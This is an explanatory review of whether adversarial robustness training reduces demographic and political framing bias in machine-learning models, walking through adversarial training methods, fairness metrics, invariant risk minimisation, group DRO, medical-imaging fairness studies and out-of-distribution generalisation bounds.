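# Does making a model robust to input perturbations reduce its demographic and framing bias?

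## What is the claim, and what do robustness, generalisation and bias mean in it?

Machine-learning models often treat demographic groups differently without good reason. A credit model may reject reliable borrowers more often in one group than in another, or a content filter may rate a sentence as abusive because it mentions gay people. Most remedies target one bias at a time, and the developer has to specify in advance which groups or words matter. Robustness research addresses a different problem, which is that small changes in a model's input can cause large changes in its output. Some researchers have proposed that making a model robust also makes it less biased, without anyone having to specify which bias to remove.

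*AdvSumm* (Gupta, Varimalla and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of demographic bias in BART, a language model trained to summarise news. When BART summarised an article about a footballer, it described him as Indian if the article named him Ram Gupta and as Vietnamese if it named him Minh Nguyen. The article gave no support for either nationality.

Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *When Do Pre-Training Biases Propagate to Downstream Tasks?*, had already measured how common this error is. They took Wikipedia biographies that state a person's nationality and changed only the name, replacing it with one from another country. When they replaced the French sprinter Antoine Richard's name with Naoki Tsukahara, BART wrote that he was born in Tokyo to a Japanese father, although the text still described a French champion. BART made this kind of mistake in 27.1% of summaries when the new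 name was Asian and in 2.8% when it came from the Americas.

### The argument in four steps

Gupta and colleagues reason from cases like this to a general remedy:

1. Models learn spurious correlations, that is, patterns that predict the right output in the training data but not in the population where people use the model. These lead to unfair treatment of some groups.
2. Reducing bias is therefore a matter of generalisation: the model has to perform well across diverse groups.
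3. Robustness to input perturbations can improve generalisation. An input perturbation is a change to a model's input, or to its internal numerical representation, that should not change the correct output.
4. Adversarial training, which makes models robust, should therefore reduce several kinds of bias at once, with no part of it designed for any one of them.

Step 1 fits the nationality errors fairly well. Ladhak and colleagues also prompted BART, before any training on summaries, to complete sentences such as "[Name] is a citizen of ...". It named the matching country for 71% of the Asian names and 14% of those from the Americas. The countries it predicted most accurately tended to be the ones it later wrongly inserted into summaries most often (a rank correlation of about 0.8). Names do carry some information about nationality, but relying on it misleads a summariser because the article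 already gives the person's nationality.

For step 2, Gupta and colleagues cite two papers. *Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning* (Adragna, Madras and colleagues, 2020) treats fairness as a problem of training a model on biased data and then applying it to unbiased data. *Empirical Risk Minimization Under Fairness Constraints* (Donini, Oneto and colleagues, 2018) adds a rule to training that the error on positive cases must be about equal in two labelled groups. It proves that a model which obeys the rule on a sample will roughly obey it in the population, given enough positive examples from each group. This is weaker support for step 2, because what generalises is a fairness rule that the developer chose and imposed. Gupta and colleagues also object that methods of this family typically need experts to label the subgroups. So the support for step 2 comes largely from methods that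 need the groups to be specified, whereas step 4 leaves them unspecified.

For step 3 they cite a 2009 textbook, *Robust Optimization*, by Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski, and a 2021 paper by Xing, Song and Cheng on how adversarially trained models generalise. They also rely on Yi and colleagues (2021), who give a guarantee for models given data from a new distribution.

### How adversarial training works

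Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters, written $\theta$, to make its average loss small. The loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ is a number that grows as the model's output for the input $x$ gets further from the correct output $y$. In adversarial training an algorithm first alters the input, within a size limit, to push the loss as high as it can. The model then trains on the altered input with the original correct answer. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put both parts into one objective:

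$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The inner maximum is the worst permitted change $\delta$ to a single example. The outer minimum is the choice of parameters that makes the average loss in those worst cases as low as possible. The perturbation set $S$ contains all the permitted changes. A common choice of $S$ lets each coordinate of the input, such as the brightness of one pixel, change by at most a small amount $\varepsilon$. The method needs such a limit because a large enough change turns a handwritten 3 into a 7 while the label is still 3.

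Nobody can usually compute the inner maximum exactly, so practitioners approximate it. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the cheapest approximation, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ shows whether raising or lowering each coordinate increases the loss. FGSM uses only these directions, moving every coordinate by the full $\varepsilon$ in the direction that increases the loss. Such small moves can have a large effect because they add up. In a linear model, which multiplies each coordinate by a weight and sums the results, they shift the output by $\varepsilon m n$, where $n$ is the number of coordinates and $m$ is the average size of the weights. With 10,000 pixels and an average weight of 0.1, moving each pixel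 by 0.01 shifts the output by 10.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

Each step has size $\alpha$ and uses a newly computed gradient. If the result lands outside the permitted region, the projection $\Pi$ moves it to the nearest point inside. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around the same image and kept reaching nearly the same loss. From this, they conjecture that a model that withstands PGD will withstand any attack that relies only on gradients.

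The training does make models more robust to the perturbations it targets. Goodfellow and colleagues had a digit classifier that got 89.4% of FGSM-altered digits wrong, while a model of the same kind trained on a mixture of clean and altered digits got 17.9% wrong. Training with random noise of comparable size instead left the error rate at 86% to 90%, so a model can train on many small perturbations and still fail on those chosen to cause errors. Errors on unaltered test digits also fell, from 0.94% to 0.84%. This is only somewhat encouraging for step 3, because the test digits came from the same source as the training digits, and step 3 requires out-of-distribution generalisation, meaning good performance on data from a different distribution than the training data.

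*Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (Cresswell, 2025) reports that adversarial training tends to lower accuracy on unaltered inputs and to widen the differences in accuracy between classes. Classes are the categories a model predicts, such as "cat" or "truck". They need not correspond to demographic groups, but the finding still runs against the expectation in step 4.

Words cannot be perturbed by adding a small number such as 0.01, so Gupta and colleagues apply FGSM to the numerical representation that the model computes from the article. Their method differs from adversarial debiasing, which trains a model against a second model that tries to guess a person's protected attribute, such as race or sex.

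### Robust to what?

The term "robust" is incomplete unless we say which changes the model is supposed to withstand. The four-step argument draws on research about three quite different kinds of change.

Standard adversarial training aims to make a model robust to arbitrary small perturbations. A model is robust in this sense if its output or loss stays nearly constant throughout the perturbation set, which is a small region around each input. This set contains no information about people.

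Robustness to changes of demographic attribute is a more pointed demand. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, report a classifier that gave "Some people are gay" a 98% chance of being toxic and "Some people are straight" a 2% chance. They require that the score $f$ stay within a tolerance $\epsilon$ under every such swap:

$$|f(x) - f(x')| \le \epsilon \quad \text{for all } x' \in \Phi(x)$$

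Here $\Phi(x)$ is the set of sentences made by exchanging identity words in $x$. This gives a text version of counterfactual fairness, which requires that the prediction for a person would be the same had their protected attribute been different. Garg and colleagues regard the swapped sentences as a specific subset of adversarial examples, which is the closest link between fairness and robustness in this literature. However, someone has to supply the list of words, and some swaps should change the answer, such as changing "That's so gay" to "That's so straight", because only the first is a common insult.

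Robustness to shifts between populations concerns changes in the mixture of cases, not changes to individual inputs. Adragna and colleagues built training sets of online comments in which 80% or 90% of the toxic comments concerned a particular group, such as Muslims, and a test set in which only 10% did. A classifier that had learned to treat the topic as a sign of toxicity would do badly on the test set and be unfair to comments about Muslims. The experimenters designed this set-up so that bias and poor generalisation would be the same fault.

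*AdvSumm* trains its model against arbitrary small perturbations, tests for nationality bias by swapping names, and connects the two through work on population shift. Gupta and colleagues describe a changed name as a small change in the input text, and it does alter only a couple of words in a long article. But the training perturbations are applied to the model's internal representation, where a changed name may not be a small change. A model could therefore be stable against every perturbation used in training and still react to a new name.

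### Measuring bias between groups

Most of the classification studies report a group gap, which is the difference between demographic groups in a model's error rate or in its rate of favourable decisions. Studies use several such gaps, and the same model can have a small gap on one measure and a large gap on another. In an invented example, a lender's model decides on 200 loan applications.

| | Group A | Group B |
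|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would repay | 60 | 40 |
| Would repay and get a loan | 48 | 24 |
| Would default | 40 | 60 |
| Would default and get a loan | 12 | 12 |

Demographic parity requires equal rates of positive predictions, here loans granted, across groups. Group A gets 60 loans per 100 applicants and Group B gets 36, a gap of 24 percentage points.

Equal opportunity requires equal true-positive rates, which are calculated only over the people who would repay. The rate is 80% in Group A (48 out of 60) and 60% in Group B (24 out of 40), a gap of 20 percentage points.

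Equalised odds also requires equal false-positive rates among those who would default. Here those rates are 12 out of 40 (30%) and 12 out of 60 (20%). Adragna and colleagues average the differences in true-positive and false-positive rates, which gives 15 points in this example.

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed equalised odds and equal opportunity because they found demographic parity unsatisfactory. A lender could meet demographic parity by choosing carefully in one group and at random in the other, provided the approval rates matched. Demographic parity also rules out a perfect predictor whenever the groups' true outcome rates differ. A model that never erred would lend to 60 people in Group A and 40 in Group B, a gap of 20 points, but it would have no gap under equalised odds or equal opportunity. The choice of measure therefore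 affects whether better generalisation appears to bring fairness, since a more accurate model can move towards equalised odds while staying far from demographic parity.

None of these measures tests what would happen if the same person, or the same sentence, had a different identity. Garg and colleagues point out that a classifier can satisfy equalised odds and fail counterfactual fairness completely. If two identity words never appear in the same kinds of sentence, the classifier may be right about every sentence in the data and still change its answer whenever someone swaps the words. A classifier can also satisfy counterfactual fairness and fail equalised odds, by giving both versions of each sentence the same answer but being right only about the sentences in which one of the two words normally appears.

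A gap can also close because outcomes get worse for the better-off group, which is called levelling down. If the lender refuses 12 more of the reliable borrowers in Group A, the true-positive rate there drops from 80% to 60% and the equal-opportunity gap disappears, but nobody in Group B is better off. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that methods which enforce equality between groups tend to level down, and that this is rarely justifiable. In cancer screening, for instance, it means missing tumours that the earlier system would have caught. They would rather set a minimum acceptable rate for every group. For the lender, a minimum of 80% would mean approving 8 more reliable borrowers in Group B, which also closes the gap.

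Robustness makes this worry more pressing, because a model that gives the same output for every input is useless but perfectly robust to perturbations, and it also satisfies demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalised odds. A study that reports a smaller gap after robustness training therefore has to report each group's rates before anyone can call the result an improvement.

### Two meanings of framing bias

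The second bias in *AdvSumm* is political framing bias, which is slant in the wording or selection of facts in generated text. In *NeuS*, the source of the data Gupta and colleagues use, Lee, Bang and colleagues (2022) divide it into informational and lexical framing bias. Informational framing bias comes from the choice of facts. When the Trump administration held back military aid to Ukraine, the centrist headline reported the hold and its timing, while a right-leaning headline added that the administration had "corruption concerns" and was decrying a media "frenzy". Lexical framing bias comes from the choice of words, as when one outlet writes "suspect" and "protester" where another, covering the same shooting, writes "gunman" and "victim".

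Lim, Kim and Whang (2026), in *DeFrame*, use "framing" in the sense of the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman, who showed in 1981 that people answer differently when the same information reaches them in different words. One of their pairs is "men are more rational than women" and "women are more emotional than men". (The two sentences are not strictly equivalent, though they do express one stereotype.) Lim and colleagues take a bias score, average it over prompts in positive wording, $P^+$, and over their counterparts in negative wording, $P^-$, and subtract:

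$$FD = \mathrm{Bias}(P^+) - \mathrm{Bias}(P^-)$$

Framing disparity is a model's bias score under positive wording minus its score under negative wording. On questions about gender from BBQ, a multiple-choice test of social stereotypes, Mistral-7b scored 7.4 under positive wording and 21.5 under negative wording, a disparity of about −14. Framing disparity does not measure political slant. A model with a disparity of zero can still be biased, since its score could be equally high under both wordings.

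Some of the robustness literature uses "bias" in a purely numerical sense. In *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026) study how typos and format changes in a prompt disturb a language model. Such noise can shift the average output of one of the model's internal components away from its value on the clean prompt, which they call "perturbation-induced bias". The simplest version of their "debiasing" subtracts a constant to compensate for this shift, and the calculation does not involve demographic groups.

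## Is bias a failure to generalise?

Steps 1 and 2 hold in at least one kind of case, where prejudice has distorted the training labels but the model is evaluated against the correct ones. A model that copies the prejudice is then unfair and inaccurate for the same reason, so correcting one fault should help correct the other.

Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019) simulated such a case in *Unlocking Fairness*, since nobody has the correct labels for real hiring decisions. They gave each simulated person a true label and a recorded label, and randomly altered some of the recorded labels in a way that depended on the person's group. The true labels did not depend on group, an assumption known as "we're all equal". The researchers also used COMPAS, a set of records about defendants in Florida, treating its reoffending labels as true and adding the distortion themselves.

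They then trained several classifiers on the recorded labels. Three of these also aimed at demographic parity, two of them through a penalty added to the ordinary loss:

$$C = \left(\bar{p}_P - \bar{p}_U\right)^2$$

Here $\bar{p}_P$ and $\bar{p}_U$ are the average predicted probabilities of a positive label in the protected group and in everyone else. When Wick and colleagues scored the classifiers against the recorded labels, the fairer ones were sometimes less accurate, the trade-off most earlier studies describe. But when scored against the true labels, the fairer classifiers were more accurate than ordinarily trained ones, and the gap grew as the recorded labels became more distorted.

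This is the best case for treating bias as poor generalisation, but Wick and colleagues improved accuracy by imposing fairness, whereas step 2 needs better generalisation to produce fairness. The benefit also depended on the assumption about groups. On a version of COMPAS in which the groups' true rates differed, the fairness methods reduced accuracy even against the true labels, and improved it only once the distortion was large enough.

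In a second experiment, Wick and colleagues added selection bias, where the training sample does not represent the population. They made positive examples from the protected group rarer in the training sample only. Ordinary training then disadvantaged the protected group, but the two methods that enforced parity on the training sample disadvantaged everyone else. The third method calculated its penalty on unlabelled data without the selection bias, and its rates stayed nearly equal across groups.

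Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024), in *How to be fair?*, explain why overshooting happens. They prove that if selection bias harms only one of two groups, even the correct model will generally show a demographic-parity gap on the biased sample. In an invented example, half the people in each group have a strong credit record and an 80% chance of repaying, and half have a weak record and a 20% chance. The correct model gives both groups an average score of 50%. If half of the repayers are removed from one group's sample, it loses more people with strong records than with weak ones, so the correct model's average score in that sample drops to 44%. A method that forces the two averages to match will move away from the correct model, so a developer has to know how the bias arose to repair it.

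### Learning only what holds in every environment

Step 2 requires that improving generalisation reduces bias. Adragna and colleagues tested this by checking whether a method intended for out-of-distribution generalisation, with no fairness measure in its objective, shrank the group gaps. The method, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), requires training data from several sources, called environments, such as different online forums, and looks for patterns that hold in all of them.

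IRM splits the model into a part $\Phi$ that turns an input into features and a part $w$ that makes a prediction from those features. It then solves

$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\hat{w}} R^e(\hat{w} \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every training environment } e$$

where $R^e$ is the average loss in environment $e$. The constraint says that one and the same $w$ must be the best possible choice in every environment. If the link between a feature and the label is strong in one forum and weak in another, the best $w$ differs between them, so $\Phi$ has to leave that feature out. This problem is too hard to solve directly, and practitioners replace the constraint with a penalty:

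$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e} \left[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \left\| \nabla_{w|w=1.0}\, R^e(w \circ \Phi) \right\|^2 \right]$$

Here $w$ is a number, fixed at 1, that multiplies the model's output. The gradient measures how much an environment's loss would change if $w$ moved slightly away from 1, and it is zero when 1 is the best value for that environment. A larger $\lambda$ puts more weight on invariance and less on fitting the training data.

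Annotators had marked about 28% of the news-site comments about Black people as toxic, compared with 11% of all comments. Adragna and colleagues made this correlation much stronger in the two training environments and reversed it in the test environment. In every environment, half of the comments were toxic and half concerned the identity. They repeated the experiment for four identities, using simple classifiers whose input was a pre-trained language model's numerical summary of each comment. The table gives their results on the test environment, with accuracy in per cent and gaps in percentage points.

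| Identity | Accuracy: ordinary → IRM | Equalised-odds gap: ordinary → IRM | Demographic-parity gap: ordinary → IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 48.2 → 58.1 | 49.6 → 29.8 | 10.3 → 2.4 |
| Muslim | 48.6 → 57.0 | 48.8 → 32.5 | 9.8 → 2.0 |
| LGBTQ | 55.7 → 60.5 | 38.2 → 23.6 | 2.3 → 4.3 |
| Neurodiverse | 63.0 → 62.5 | 26.9 → 25.0 | 5.5 → 5.4 |

For three of the four identities, accuracy rose and the equalised-odds gap fell, as step 2 predicts. For neurodiversity, which here covers mental illness and learning disability, almost nothing changed. The demographic-parity gap for LGBTQ comments grew slightly, but that gap is a poor measure of bias in this experiment because 10% of the comments about the identity in the test environment were toxic, compared with 90% of the others. A classifier that made no mistakes would therefore have a gap of 80 points.

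The gains are also smaller than they look. Half of the comments were toxic, so a coin toss would score 50%, and ordinary training on the data about Black people scored lower. IRM reached 58.1%, but Adragna and colleagues estimate that a classifier that completely ignored the spurious correlation could reach about 80%. IRM was also less accurate than ordinary training on data like the training data, scoring 80.6% against 85.3%.

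To check that invariance caused the improvement, the researchers gave both classifiers an explicit marker showing whether each comment concerned the identity. On the data about Black people, accuracy then fell from 48.2% to 38.8% with ordinary training but only from 58.1% to 56.0% with IRM, so IRM did rely less on identity.

IRM probably relied on the length of the comment instead. Adragna and colleagues represented each comment both as the sum of its word vectors and as their average. The two point in the same direction and carry the same information about meaning, but the sum tends to be larger for longer comments. With sums, IRM scored 62.3% on the test environment. With averages, it scored 50.0% on both the training and the test distributions, which is no better than guessing. Length happened to predict toxicity in all of these environments, though it does not make a comment toxic, and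 Adragna and colleagues warn that it would work less well as a predictor on Twitter, which limits length. IRM therefore still used a shortcut, although it was less unfair to the groups in question than the one IRM removed.

For each method, Adragna and colleagues tried 50 random combinations of training settings, discarded those that overfitted, and kept the one with the highest accuracy on the training and test distributions combined. Earlier work on IRM also chose settings this way, and doing so gave both methods the same advantage. But a developer who does not yet know the population the model will be used on cannot tune it this way. The developer also needs environments in which the unwanted correlation varies. Adragna and colleagues created these using identity labels. They suggest that real sub-forums might vary enough without such labels, but they did not test this.

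Choraria, Ferwana and colleagues (2021) argue in *Balancing Robustness and Fairness via Partial Invariance* that even if IRM works as intended, the patterns shared by all environments may be too few to make good predictions. For example, comments in an ethnic community's forum may contain expressions with a meaning particular to that community, and a hate-speech detector that discards them will classify the community's comments less accurately. In the paper's simplest simulation, each environment has its own best cut-off between two classes, and the only cut-off that is best for all of them is at infinity, which gives everyone the same prediction. They propose grouping similar environments and requiring invariance only within each group, which often lowered the error rate but made results somewhat less equal between environments. They also cite work showing that well-tuned ordinary training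 outperforms IRM on several standard benchmarks, so the result on toxic comments may not be typical.

### Good performance on average can hide a failing group

Step 2 speaks of generalising "across diverse groups", but developers usually measure generalisation by average performance on new data. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, show how far the two can come apart. They study group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which replaces the average loss with the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

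$$\min_\theta \max_{g \in G} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\left[L(\theta, x, y)\right]$$

The objective resembles that of adversarial training, except that the maximum is over groups $g$ rather than perturbations of a single input. $P_g$ is the distribution of examples in group $g$. Each group combines a label with a value of the attribute that misleads the model. In one task, the model classified celebrities' hair as blond or dark from photographs. Blond men were the smallest group, with 1,387 of 162,770 training photographs, so a model could do well by associating blond hair with women.

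| Training method | Average test accuracy (%) | Accuracy in the worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, usual settings | 94.8 | 41.1 |
| Group DRO, usual settings | 94.7 | 41.1 |
| Ordinary, strong regularisation | 95.8 | 37.8 |
| Group DRO, strong regularisation | 93.5 | 86.7 |

With the usual settings, group DRO brought no improvement, because a large network can fit every training example perfectly. The training loss is then close to zero in every group, so group DRO has no worst group to improve, and the failure appears only on new data. Regularisation, here a penalty on large parameter values, stops the network from memorising the rare examples, so fitting some examples better means fitting others worse. Ordinary training then produces more errors in the small group, which group DRO helps prevent.

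The third row matters most for step 2. Regularisation, a standard way to improve generalisation, raised average accuracy by a point but lowered accuracy in the worst group by about three points. On a bird-photograph task, the same change lowered worst-group accuracy under ordinary training by about 39 points, from 60.0% to 21.3%. Better generalisation helped the worst-off group only when the training objective took the groups into account. Group DRO requires a group label for every training example, though not once the model is in use.

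Donini and colleagues' method, from the other work that Gupta and colleagues cite for step 2, also needs group labels. Its guarantee covers new people from the population that was sampled, but not people from a different population.

### Does fairness survive a move to another hospital?

Medical imaging offers a more natural test, because hospitals differ in ways that no experimenter designed. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston and tested them on X-rays from California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam. The models covered four diagnostic tasks, four demographic attributes and six training methods. The main measure was underdiagnosis, or how often a model missed disease in one group compared with another.

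In the Boston data, ordinary models missed cases of enlarged heart at rates that differed by about 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Group DRO and a form of adversarial debiasing could close this gap on the same data with little loss in overall performance.

Yang and colleagues also found that the models with the best overall performance in Boston performed best elsewhere, in all 16 combinations of task and attribute. Fairness carried over less consistently. When the task was to detect fluid around the lungs and the attribute was age, the fairness gaps in Boston and elsewhere were almost perfectly correlated (0.98). For collapsed lungs, with sex and race combined, the correlation was −0.50, so the models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. Five of the 16 combinations had a negative correlation and three more had only a weak positive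 one. If unfairness were simply a form of poor generalisation, one would expect models that generalise well to stay fair too, but here fairness often did not carry over although diagnostic performance did.

In one of their examples, a model trained on the Californian X-rays wrongly declared ill women and ill men healthy at nearly the same rate. On the Boston X-rays, that error rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 points for men, which produced a gap of 3.2 points.

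A developer who has only local data can still choose a model that is more likely to be fair elsewhere. Yang and colleagues compared several ways of making this choice across 42 combinations of external dataset, task and attribute. Models whose internal representations revealed less about patients' demographic attributes had smaller gaps on the external data, and adversarial debiasing, which removes such information, did best on average. Choosing the model with the smallest local gap was not the best strategy. These results support step 1 because they suggest that demographic shortcuts cause some of the unfairness. But developers need demographic labels both to remove the demographic information and to measure how much is left.

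Later work suggests that broader training does not remove the problem. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports that a leading general-purpose model for chest X-rays underdiagnosed female, younger and Black patients in five public datasets from several countries. The model's gaps between demographic groups were consistently larger than radiologists' gaps.

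### Robust predictions from a model that still encodes the shortcut

Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, found that training for out-of-distribution performance can make shortcuts more accessible in a model's internal representation instead of removing them. They worked mainly with models that decide whether one sentence follows from another. These models often learn to classify a sentence as following from the other if it repeats a run of the other's words, and as contradicting it if it contains "not" or "never".

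Mendelson and Belinkov tested methods that first let a weak model learn the shortcut, then train the main model with less weight on examples the weak model can already solve. In one version, each example's loss is multiplied by $(1-p_b)^\gamma$, where $p_b$ is the probability that the weak model gives to the correct answer and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the correction. They then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to detect from the main model's representation of a sentence pair whether the pair contained the shortcut. They scored how easily the probe could extract this information, with higher scores meaning easier extraction.

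On test pairs built so that the repeated-words shortcut gives the wrong answer, an ordinary model was right 6.5% of the time, and the best corrected model 57.6%. The corrected model relied less on the shortcut in its answers, but the shortcut was easier to extract from its representation, with the probe's score rising from 3.2 to 4.7. Raising $\gamma$ had the same effect. Robustness and ease of extraction were positively correlated in six of seven pairings of dataset and shortcut, with correlations from 0.29 to 0.76, although each was calculated from only six to eight models. The exception was negation in one dataset, where some corrected models did not become more robust but the shortcut still became easier to extract.

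Mendelson and Belinkov stress that these are dataset biases, not social biases, and that the extra information need not be harmful, since a model must notice negation to understand a sentence. Still, a good score on an out-of-distribution test is not evidence that a model has stopped encoding the shortcut. If a developer later trains a new output layer on the same representation for another task, the shortcut could return.

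### Real differences between groups

One response is to remove all demographic information from the representation. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, argue that this can create new bias when groups really do differ in how often the outcome occurs. If the representation $Z$ has the same distribution in every group, every prediction made from it has the same distribution too, which is demographic parity. As the lending example showed, that rules out a perfect predictor when the groups' base rates, $\pi_0$ and $\pi_1$, differ. The error rates $e_0$ and $e_1$ in the two groups then obey

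$$e_0 + e_1 \ge |\pi_0 - \pi_1|$$

If a lender in that example approves the same share of both groups, its error rates for the two groups must add up to at least 20 percentage points, however good the data. The bound does not determine how the groups share these errors, and one group may bear all of them.

Parikh and colleagues compared this with a weaker requirement, that $Z$ have the same distribution only among people with the same true label. That leads to equalised odds and allows base rates to differ. On Adult, a standard dataset for predicting income, ordinary training had an equalised-odds gap of 0.28. Removing all demographic information raised the gap to 0.40 and made the predictions less accurate. The weaker requirement lowered it to 0.08 with a small loss of accuracy. However, it did not reduce the gap reliably, and on a dataset about crime in US communities it raised the gap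 from 0.20 to 0.28. The weaker requirement can also hide real differences among people with the same label. If the ill patients in one group are more severely ill, giving both groups the same distribution means treating different severities as equal.

This seems to conflict with Yang and colleagues, who had the best results after removing demographic information. Parikh and colleagues suggest that such findings arise because most well-known methods don't remove the information completely. Partial removal may help by discouraging shortcuts, while complete removal would start to discard medically relevant differences. Their experiments with methods that do and do not remove the information completely make this explanation plausible, but don't establish that it accounts for the hospital results.

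Their analysis also gives one reason why a model that is fair in one setting may not be fair in another. Suppose a disease becomes more common in one group, while ill and healthy patients in each group look the same as before. A representation that matched the groups among people with the same label will still match them, but one that matched the groups overall generally will not, because the mix of ill and healthy patients has changed. Real hospitals also differ in their images and patients, so even the match among people with the same label may not hold across them. The analysis does not settle when a model should treat groups differently, which depends on the task as well as the statistics.

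### Labels that are wrong in the test data too

The argument so far depends on the test labels being correct. If the same prejudice has distorted both the training and test labels, better generalisation only makes the model reproduce that prejudice more faithfully.

*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) reported that annotators were more likely to mark posts as offensive when they were written in African American English, and that classifiers trained on such labels learned the same tendency. Suppose a test set contains 200 harmless posts, half of them in this dialect, and annotators wrongly mark 20 of the dialect posts as toxic but make no other mistakes. A classifier that reproduces every label will have 100% accuracy and no measured gap in equalised odds, although it wrongly flags a fifth of the dialect posts. A classifier that correctly passes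 all 200 posts will have 90% accuracy.

IRM keeps any pattern that holds in every environment, so it does not protect against a prejudice that annotators share across all the forums that supply the data. Adragna and colleagues acknowledge that biased annotation may make it harder to find the right invariant features in their data. The same annotation process produced their training and test labels, so their equalised-odds gaps measure agreement with the annotators, which may differ from fairness to the people who wrote the comments.

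Sometimes the labels accurately record the wrong thing. Favier and colleagues cite Obermeyer and colleagues' work on a widely used American healthcare algorithm that predicted patients' costs as a stand-in for their medical needs. Hospitals and insurers had spent less on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs, so Black patients were on average sicker than white patients with the same risk score. More accurate predictions of cost would not have helped. Raising Black patients' scores until the group averages matched would not be enough either, because the correction has to reach the patients who are actually sicker.

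Without outside information, a developer often cannot tell how large the correction should be. Favier and colleagues give a toy dataset of 90 men and 90 women in which 56% of the men and 44% of the women have the favourable label. If the developer assumes that the true rates are equal and that biased labelling alone caused the recorded difference, the data are consistent with any common rate from 33% to 67%. At 33%, the labels have mostly been too generous, especially to men, and at 67% they have mostly been too harsh, especially to women. Without the assumption of equal rates, the recorded difference could also be real.

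## Does stability under small perturbations guarantee good performance across groups?

Step 3, that robustness to input perturbations can improve generalisation, is supported by a proof. Yi, Hou and colleagues (2021), in *Improved OOD Generalization via Adversarial Training and Pre-training*, prove that if small changes to the inputs barely change a model's loss, the model will do about as well on a slightly different population as on its training data. ("OOD" stands for out-of-distribution.) But the theorem concerns only average loss over a whole population, and only populations close to the training population, so it doesn't cover many of the shifts that matter for bias.

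### From perturbed inputs to shifted populations

Yi and colleagues measure how far apart two populations are with the Wasserstein distance, which is based on how far the inputs in one population must move to turn it into the other. An input might be a photograph or a loan application written as a list of numbers. In the version called $W_\infty$, the length of a move is the largest change to any one coordinate, and the distance is the length of the longest move when the moves are chosen to make that length as small as possible. If every photograph in a collection gets darker and no pixel changes by more than 0.02, the new collection is within a $W_\infty$ distance of 0.02 from the old one. Another version, $W_2$, takes a kind of average over all the moves, so it can stay small even if a few of them are long.

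The link between perturbations and populations is an equation:

$$\sup_{P:\,W_\infty(P_0,P)\le r} \mathbb{E}_{P}\left[f(x)\right] \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{P_0}\left[\sup_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le r} f(x+\delta)\right]$$

$P_0$ is the training population, $f(x)$ is the model's expected loss on input $x$, and $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change that the perturbation $\delta$ makes to any coordinate. The left side is the highest average loss over all populations within distance $r$ of $P_0$. The right side is the average loss when an attacker moves each input to the point within $r$ where the loss is highest. The two are equal because moving every input this way produces a population within distance $r$ of $P_0$, and no other population within that distance has a higher average loss. Adversarial training tries to minimise the right side.

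### What the theorem promises

A model is input-robust, in Yi and colleagues' sense, if its loss on the $n$ training examples changes by at most $\epsilon$ on average, even under the worst perturbation of size $2r$:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\sup_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le 2r}\left|f(x_i+\delta)-f(x_i)\right|\le\epsilon$$

If a model meets this condition, then with probability at least $1-\eta$

$$\left|\sup_{P:\,W_\infty(P_0,P)\le r}\mathbb{E}_P\left[f(x)\right]-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}f(x_i)\right|\;\le\;\epsilon+M\sqrt{\frac{(2d)^{\frac{2D}{r^2}+1}\log 2+2\log(1/\eta)}{n}}$$

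The left side compares the average loss in the worst nearby population with the average loss on the training examples. On the right, $M$ is the model's largest possible loss on any input, and $d$ is the number of coordinates in an input. $D$ is the greatest distance between any two inputs, where distance is the sum of the differences over all coordinates. The small probability $\eta$ allows for an unrepresentative sample.

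The proof divides the space of possible inputs into cells no wider than $r$. An input that starts in the same cell as a training example and then moves by up to $r$ ends up within $2r$ of that example, which is why the condition uses $2r$. The model's loss on it must therefore be close to its loss on the training example. The square root accounts for the chance that the sample contains too many examples from some cells and too few from others, and the large power of $2d$ is an upper limit on the number of cells. The bound does not depend on the size of the model, which Yi and colleagues count as an advantage over earlier bounds.

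Adversarial training can meet the condition. The loss on a perturbed example equals the loss on the original plus the increase from the perturbation, so training on perturbed examples reduces both. Yi and colleagues show that if the average worst-case loss in training is at most $\epsilon$, then so is the ordinary training loss, and the model is input-robust with a tolerance of $2\epsilon$. If the lowest achievable worst-case loss is $\epsilon_0$, then after $T$ training steps the average loss in any nearby population is at most $3\epsilon_0$ plus a term that shrinks roughly as $1/T$ and a sampling term like the one above.

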